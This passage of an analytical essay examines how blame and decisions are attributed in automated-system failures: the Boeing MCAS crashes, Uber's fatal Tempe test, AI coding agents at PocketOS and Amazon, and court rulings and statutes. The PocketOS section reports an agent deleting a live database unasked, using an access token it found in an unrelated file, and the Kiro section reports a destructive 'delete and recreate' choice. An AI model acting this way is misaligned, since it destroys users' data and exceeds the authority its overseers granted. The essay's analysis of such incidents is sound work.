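The analysis first lists Boeing's promise to the airlines that the MAX flies like the previous 737 and that pilots need no simulator training to switch between them. It then lists Boeing's promise to the FAA that MCAS will deal with the differences and that pilots needn't know it exists. Only the first promise has airlines and pilots in its scope. Comparing the two shows that Boeing could keep pilots uninformed and still present this as part of a coherent plan.

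The method also covers commercial pressure. Bergstra and Burgess report that Southwest Airlines was to receive a million dollars for each MAX it had bought if its pilots needed simulator training. An investigator who looked only at the flight could miss Boeing's incentive to keep the two models alike.

It also helps to distinguish a fault, in which a component can't keep its promise, from a flaw, in which the promise doesn't suit the purpose. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor had a fault, while MCAS had a flaw. Bergstra and Burgess cite the computer scientist Peter Ladkin's related point that even if new software solves the problem, that doesn't mean the original programmers made a mistake, since they may have correctly built what they were asked to build.

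The purpose of MCAS is in dispute. The law professor Bradley Wendel suggested that it should act only if both sensors agree. Bergstra and Burgess reply that if MCAS was meant to prevent stalls, this requirement would make it more likely to do nothing when the danger was real. Relying on one sensor is harder to defend if MCAS was meant only to make the aircraft feel familiar.

The main weakness is that Bergstra and Burgess wrote many of the promises themselves, based on public information. They consider it an advantage that they can state a promise without proving that anyone made it. The list is therefore a good source of questions for an inquiry, but it is poor evidence of what Boeing told the FAA and can't correct the official findings. For example, they present the lack of a warning about disagreeing sensors as a deliberate choice to avoid overloading pilots, whereas KNKT describes the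 warning as an intended feature that should have worked. They also write that MCAS operates with the flaps down, but it operates with them up.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The official findings are in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

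The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept changing its classification of her, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. That left 0.2 seconds before the impact.

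Streetsblog (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the car had been travelling at 43 miles per hour and hit Herzberg at 39. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but CollisionWeek notes that this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The operator was watching a video on a mobile device. At 43 miles per hour, a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly twice its stopping distance on a dry road. The road was dry and lit, so an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake.

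Uber's choices made the operator's attention more important. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software could have prevented the death even with the same operator.

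The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. Both pass the but-for test. Ranking the operator's failure first can be defended because watching the road was the operator's job, which is the kind of appeal to what is normal that Halpern describes. But the NTSB's recommendations imply a different emphasis. According to The Nation Thailand, the NTSB wanted companies applying to test such cars to have a plan for managing "operator inattentiveness". If companies should expect operators to lose attention, relying on one operator's attention was itself a serious mistake.

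IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists limited public oversight alongside the failures of the operator and the company. The state could have set conditions before the tests began, but it had no part in what happened on the road that night, so nobody could have identified this failure from a log of the car's last six seconds.

### An agent that deleted a database

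In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. Its founder gives one side of the story, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company that hosted the database, Railway, gives the other, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither is an independent inquiry, but they agree on most of the sequence:

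1. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
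4. The agent sent a single command to Railway's programming interface. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. A user who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface had no such delay.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway didn't let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Crane believed the backups were gone and restored a three-month-old copy, but Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster.

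Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says much less about PocketOS's own choices, such as keeping a powerful token where the agent could find it. Abdelwahab accepts several failings in Railway's design but also uses the article to promote Railway's other products for agents. Both are most convincing where they admit something that doesn't help their own side.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as a confession. The reply fits the known facts, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that assumed it had done wrong. That makes it much weaker evidence of the agent's reasons than a record made before the agent ran the command would be.

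By Bergstra's definition, nobody took a decision to delete the live database, because the agent chose a step and carried it out at once, which is action determination. PocketOS hadn't given it authority to delete anything, but Railway's system treated whoever held the token as authorised. As with the signed tokens in the last section, valid credentials showed that the system permitted the action, but not that anyone at PocketOS wanted it.

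An earlier case is harder to assess. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, describes a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It said the interruption affected one cost-management service in one of its 39 regions, and denied a second incident that the Financial Times had reported.

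The two explanations are compatible, since the permissions may have been too broad and the agent may also have chosen a destructive way to use them. If either narrower permissions or a different choice by Kiro would have been enough to prevent the interruption, both were causes. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have made the same choice. The Decoder reports that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, and that Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Without the trace, outsiders can't tell how much the agent's choice mattered.

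### Who was in the crumple zone?

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the blame for a system's failure falls on an operator who had little control over the system. To tell whether a case fits, we have to ask how much control the operator really had, as well as who was blamed.

The Lion Air pilots fit the description well. They were officially in command, but software they had never heard of was working against them, and their own corrections restarted it. Bergstra and Burgess note that Boeing initially pointed to pilot error. The KNKT report largely reversed this by showing what Boeing had assumed about pilots. But one of the nine contributing factors it lists, quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, is the crew's weaknesses in manual flying, checklists and communication, which had also appeared in training.

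The Ethiopian report illustrates the opposite danger. Investigators who avoid discussing what the crew did may protect the pilots from unfair blame, but other airlines then learn less about how to train their own pilots.

The Tempe operator fits Elish's idea of the crumple zone less well. The operator could have braked at any time, and nothing prevented them from watching the road. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous task with no colleague to notice a lapse, and designed software that relied on that person in an emergency. The operator was at fault and also partly shielded the company, since the official probable cause concerns the operator's behaviour. Elish's idea is helpful here only if we don't take it to mean that the person in the crumple zone is innocent.

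In the PocketOS case, no human was supervising the agent when it sent the command. Crane blamed the suppliers, and the "confession" makes readers more likely to blame the agent. Amazon's phrase "user error" is closer to a moral crumple zone, because it directs attention to the engineers. Whether the phrase is unfair depends on who set Kiro's permissions and whether they could have known what Kiro would do with them. An engineer who deliberately gave Kiro broad access would have had more control than the Lion Air pilots did. People in the shared-driving experiments also tended to blame the human driver more than the automated one when both made mistakes, but only an inquiry can establish how much control a particular person had.

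### What investigators look for, and why

Accident investigators can add events as they discover them, whereas experimenters have to choose in advance which events to include. The investigators of the Lion Air crash didn't know at the start that a sensor repair a year earlier would matter. They could trace the sensor back to the workshop, test the equipment there and compare two crews who had faced the same fault. They could also find out what was missing from the records. The previous captain had reported the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking control column or the use of the cutout switches, so neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew knew how serious the problem had been.

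An inquiry into the loan refusal might find something similar. Suppose another clerk had noticed a mix-up between namesakes the day before, reversed the draft and recorded only "corrected". The trace of our applicant's case would be complete, but it wouldn't show that the lender could have found the fault a day earlier. An investigator would learn that by talking to the clerks.

Inquiries also have limits that experiments don't. Investigators know the outcome, which can make a warning seem clearer than it was at the time. They can't rerun the flight with different pilots, and they have no answer key for checking whether they have found every important cause. Experts with access to the same flight recorders can also produce quite different accounts, as they did in the dispute over the Ethiopian crash.

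The purpose of an inquiry affects its findings too. KNKT states that it investigates only to improve safety, that its reports don't imply blame or liability, and that they may be misleading if used for any other purpose. Its findings include conditions that didn't cause the accident but are needed to understand it. Investigators with this aim look for things that someone can change. The NTSB told the US Senate that KNKT had repeated seven of the NTSB's recommendations and added 25 more, addressed to seven organisations. A long list is useful for preventing accidents because each recipient can remove a different weakness, but the number of findings about Boeing or the airline doesn't measure that company's share of the blame.

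The same caution applies to repairs. Railway added a 48-hour delay to its programming interface, and Amazon introduced peer review. These changes show that each company could make a similar accident less likely, but whether it was negligent not to do so earlier depends on what it knew and what customers could reasonably expect. A company that expects people to treat its repairs as admissions of fault has a reason to delay them, so investigators who want to prevent the next accident are usually careful not to treat them that way.

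## What courts and statutes have said

Accident investigators can list several causes and leave liability to others, but a court has to rule on the claim before it. When a program produced the disputed result, courts and tribunals have asked different questions. The EU's Court of Justice asked which step counted as the decision, and an Australian court asked whether an official had reached a conclusion. A Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew, and a Canadian tribunal looked at whether the company had taken reasonable care.

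### A credit score as a decision

A woman known in the court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its clients took the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

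The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

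In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges checked three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The judges read it broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. They concluded that a calculated score can be a decision.
2. **It must be solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
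3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the CJEU had interpreted Article 22.

SCHUFA had argued, much as Bergstra does, that a score is preparation and the lender takes the decision. The CJEU rejected this view because two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Only an organisation that takes automated decisions has to explain the logic behind them, so SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score to OQ. The lender might have had to, but lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores.

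The judges thus started with the protection people need and worked back to what must count as a decision. That is a normal way to interpret a statute, but it means the ruling identifies the step to which certain legal duties attach and is a poor guide to who took a decision in the ordinary sense.

### The bureau's score of 430

If EU law applied to the loan example, the bureau would probably have taken a decision when its model returned the score of 430. The lender refuses everyone below 600, so the score determines the outcome unless a clerk reverses the draft. If clerks reverse one draft in two hundred, the lender clearly draws strongly on the score, but if they reverse eighty, the bureau can argue that its score only informs the lender. The CJEU didn't set a threshold.

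The lender's refusal might be a second automated decision. The CJEU considered this possibility only in passing, but an applicant could argue that a clerk who clicks "release" by reflex adds no human judgment. If that argument succeeded, both the bureau and the lender would have taken automated decisions under Article 22, even though the clerk would have taken the decision under Bergstra's definition, if only to a low degree.

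The ruling also places duties on the bureau, although its score was correct for the record it received. The lender's retrieval agent had attached the namesake's record. The applicant would need a different rule to deal with that mistake. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the organisation that controls the processing must be able to show that it complied.

### What the applicant can ask to know

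The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company considers part of the information a trade secret, it must submit that part to an authority or court, which weighs the interests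 on both sides.

This could help our applicant considerably. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. If the applicant learned that her score reflected a debt she had never owed, she would know that something was wrong, whereas a general description of how the bureau turns credit records into scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. The bureau couldn't simply send her the namesake's file, though. The judgment itself, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also deals with other people's personal data, so a court might have to look at the file for her.

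The bureau can explain how it calculated the score, but it may not know how the lender chose the record. If only the bureau took an automated decision, only the bureau owes this kind of explanation. This reverses the gap in the SCHUFA case, because the bureau now has the duty but lacks the crucial information. The applicant could try an ordinary request to the lender for the data it holds about her, which the GDPR also allows.

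### A tax letter that nobody read

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including some $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The official who handled the request spoke to both men and then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter accepted a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The official didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich used it to get a bank loan and paid the whole sum on time.

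The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains his argument that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, so it couldn't use it again to reach a worse result for him.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision of this kind requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. The official wrongly thought he had no authority to cancel so much interest, and he meant to leave that question for later. Because he had not reached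 a conclusion, the majority found that he had made no decision, despite the letter.

The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable. They thought such cases would be rare, and said the tax office would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect what an official had concluded.

The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought such cases would become more common. He wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would instead have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but the official had been given Pintarich's request to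 deal with and had the authority to grant it. Kerr compared the official to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking, and who would not be allowed to say later that the letter didn't count.

Kerr's approach is better suited to automated systems. If a decision needs a mental process, a public agency that fully automates a task may no longer be taking decisions on it, unless a statute provides otherwise. His test also puts the risk of a faulty template on the agency, which can check its letters, whereas Pintarich couldn't have known what the official was thinking. The majority did accept, however, that their description of a decision may not fit every legal issue.

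The High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal. The Tax Institute (2018) published a comment that called the question of whether there had been a decision "intellectually engaging" but practically no help in running a modern tax system.

Australian lawmakers have dealt with parts of the problem by statute. Kerr pointed to the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program can make decisions that stand as the agency's own. More recent amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations, from December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of programs that make, or substantially and directly contribute to, decisions with significant effects on people. The amendments don't change the *Pintarich* test.

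If a public agency in Australia ran our loan scheme, a clerk who considered the application and released the refusal would have taken a decision. A clerk who released it by reflex arguably would not, since nobody had reached a conclusion about this applicant. The applicant might then benefit, because the agency would still have to decide on her application, whereas Pintarich was worse off because his letter was favourable.

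### What the programmer knew

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, and the program stopped placing new orders. Within a week the exchange had hardly any orders left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

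That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the normal rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued mistake as one of its defences. A party can sometimes escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew this. In Singapore, it may also get relief if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Someone had to have the knowledge for the defence to work, but the trades took place around midnight between two programs, and no human on either side knew about them.

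In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so any knowledge behind its offers had to come from the person who wrote it, Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, because otherwise a programmer could discover a fault and let the program go on exploiting it.

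Boonen had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback, so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The trial judge found that he wanted mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events and had no plan to profit from other people's errors. The morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email no weight as evidence of what he had known earlier, because he wrote it after the contracts were made. They also thought the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine therefore had no right to cancel.

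Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that any human who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. He also argued that the law should be able to respond when a party discovers the mistake and insists on keeping the gain, which would make the morning email highly relevant. The majority objected to imagining what traders would have agreed if they had met just before the deal, because both sides had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed the trades.

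The majority's method works well for a program like Boonen's. It is harder to apply to a language model, which may give different answers to the same question and whose developers can't foresee most of what it will write. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for systems that run without human supervision. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, so they didn't settle how to treat programs that aren't.

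### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date of their ticket, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

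In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

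Liability required more than a mistake, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently made a misleading statement, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Rivers found that the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

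Rivers found Air Canada liable without needing to ask whether the chatbot had decided anything. Air Canada hadn't told him what kind of chatbot it was. His approach is practical for customers, who can rarely find out how a company's software works, but it does little to explain what went wrong inside the system. If Air Canada had bought the chatbot from another firm, the two would have had to settle between themselves who should bear the loss.

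### Statutes as of December 2026

**California.** A state law, AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the law became chapter 672 of the state's statutes on 13 October 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

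The law removes one bad argument, but its effect depends on what else a defendant can argue. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or organisations. The person who sues must also still prove every element of the claim, such as negligence, so the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

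In the loan example, a lender in California could no longer argue in its defense that its retrieval agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mix-up, though this would be hard to believe when so many people share a name. The law applies only to AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A language-model agent easily fits. A script that only compares a score with 600 may not, but a defendant would gain little by arguing that such a script had acted autonomously.

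**The United Kingdom.** The UK kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU, and Parliament replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Organisations may take such decisions more freely than in the EU, but they face tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

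Whether the clerk's involvement is "meaningful" depends on what the clerk actually did. A clerk who compares dates of birth and sometimes reverses a draft is meaningfully involved, while one who clicks by reflex probably isn't. The two may look the same in the log, so the lender would need other evidence, such as tests with known errors. A difficulty under both the British and European rules is that somebody must first establish which step was the decision. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts.

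**The European Union.** In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the cases in which organisations may take automated decisions, replacing the right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would make it easier for lenders to rely on the contract exception.

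The proposal is not law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal was missing from a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The wording could therefore still change. The present Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply until the Parliament and the member states adopt a final text.

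### Four legal methods and one refusal

The table applies each method to the loan refusal as if the applicant could use it, but the cases come from different countries and areas of law.

| Method | Source | What matters | Result for the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the decision | SCHUFA | Whether the next party draws strongly on the output | The bureau took a decision, if clerks rarely reverse drafts |
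| Require a mental process | *Pintarich* | Whether someone with authority reached a conclusion | The clerk decided, or nobody did |
| Impute knowledge | *Quoine* | What the programmer knew or should have known | Depends on whether whoever configured the retrieval agent foresaw mix-ups |
| Assign liability whoever decided | *Moffatt*; AB 316 goes part of the way | Who owed the applicant reasonable care | The lender answers if it was careless |

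Only the first two methods identify a decision, and they disagree about which event it was. This is unsurprising, because the courts were answering different questions. The CJEU was asking who must explain a score, and the Australian judges were asking whether an official had used up a power. If the applicant wants compensation, the fourth method is the most useful to her, because the lender is easy to identify, she doesn't have to reconstruct what happened inside its system, and the court doesn't have to count AI agents.

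### When the agents belong to different firms

All four cases had a fairly simple structure. SCHUFA produced one score, one official typed one letter, Boonen had written almost all of B2C2's software, and Moffatt dealt with one airline. Each method of attribution becomes harder to apply when agents from several firms contribute to a result.

**Locating the decision.** Suppose the lender buys scores from three bureaus and refuses anyone whose average is below 600. The first bureau receives the namesake's record and returns 430, while the others return 710 and 650. The average is about 597, so the lender refuses. With the right record, the first score would have been 710 and the average 690. The wrong record caused the refusal, but it isn't true that a low score from any one bureau leads to refusal in almost all cases. Each bureau can therefore deny that its score was a decision. The average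 may count as the lender's own automated decision, but the lender can't explain the scores that went into it. This situation is very close to the gap the CJEU wanted to close.

A long chain creates the opposite problem. If one firm's agent picks the record, another's calculates the score and a third's drafts the refusal, each may draw strongly on the output before it, so the SCHUFA test could find a decision at nearly every step. The applicant could then question several organisations, but the test wouldn't show which of them made the mistake.

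**Requiring a mental process.** When agents from several firms deal with one another, perhaps nobody reaches a conclusion about the individual case. Employees at each firm will have reached conclusions about general rules, as the lender's board did about the cut-off. A court following *Pintarich* would probably find that nobody took a decision. Kerr's test works better because it depends on how the outward act appears to others, but outsiders may not know which firm the act belongs to.

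**Imputing knowledge.** One company may train a model, another may write its instructions and a third may run it. The majority in *Quoine* referred to the knowledge of the programmer or the person running the algorithm, who were on the same side in that case. Separate companies may each know a fact that seems harmless on its own. The firm that built the retrieval agent knows that it matches names only, and the lender knows that no later step checks identity. The danger is obvious only to someone who knows both facts, and *Quoine* provides no rule for combining what different companies know.

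The agent itself may also notice a mistake. B2C2's program couldn't recognise that a price was absurd, but a language-model agent might write in its trace that the other side had clearly made an error, and then accept the offer. The *Quoine* majority would look for a human who knew of the mistake. If nobody read the trace until the next day, the firm might keep the profit even though its own record showed that the agent had identified it. A court could avoid this result by treating what an agent records as its firm's knowledge, but the judges in *Quoine* had no reason to consider that.

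**Assigning liability.** AB 316 would settle only part of a lawsuit over the deleted PocketOS database. Suppose a car rental business had lost bookings and sued in California. Anthropic developed the model, Cursor built the tool around it, and PocketOS used it, so none of them could argue in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously. But each could blame the others, and all three could blame Railway, whose system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The court would still have to compare causes, using logs that may be spread across four companies.

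*Moffatt* would help the rental business against PocketOS, its direct supplier, if PocketOS had been careless. It would help less against the other three companies, with which the business may have had no dealings. A stranger to the arrangement, such as the defence contractor in Arbel and colleagues' story about the router, would be in a still weaker position. Before arguing about carelessness, the contractor would have to find out whose agents had entered its network and show that their owners owed it a duty of care.
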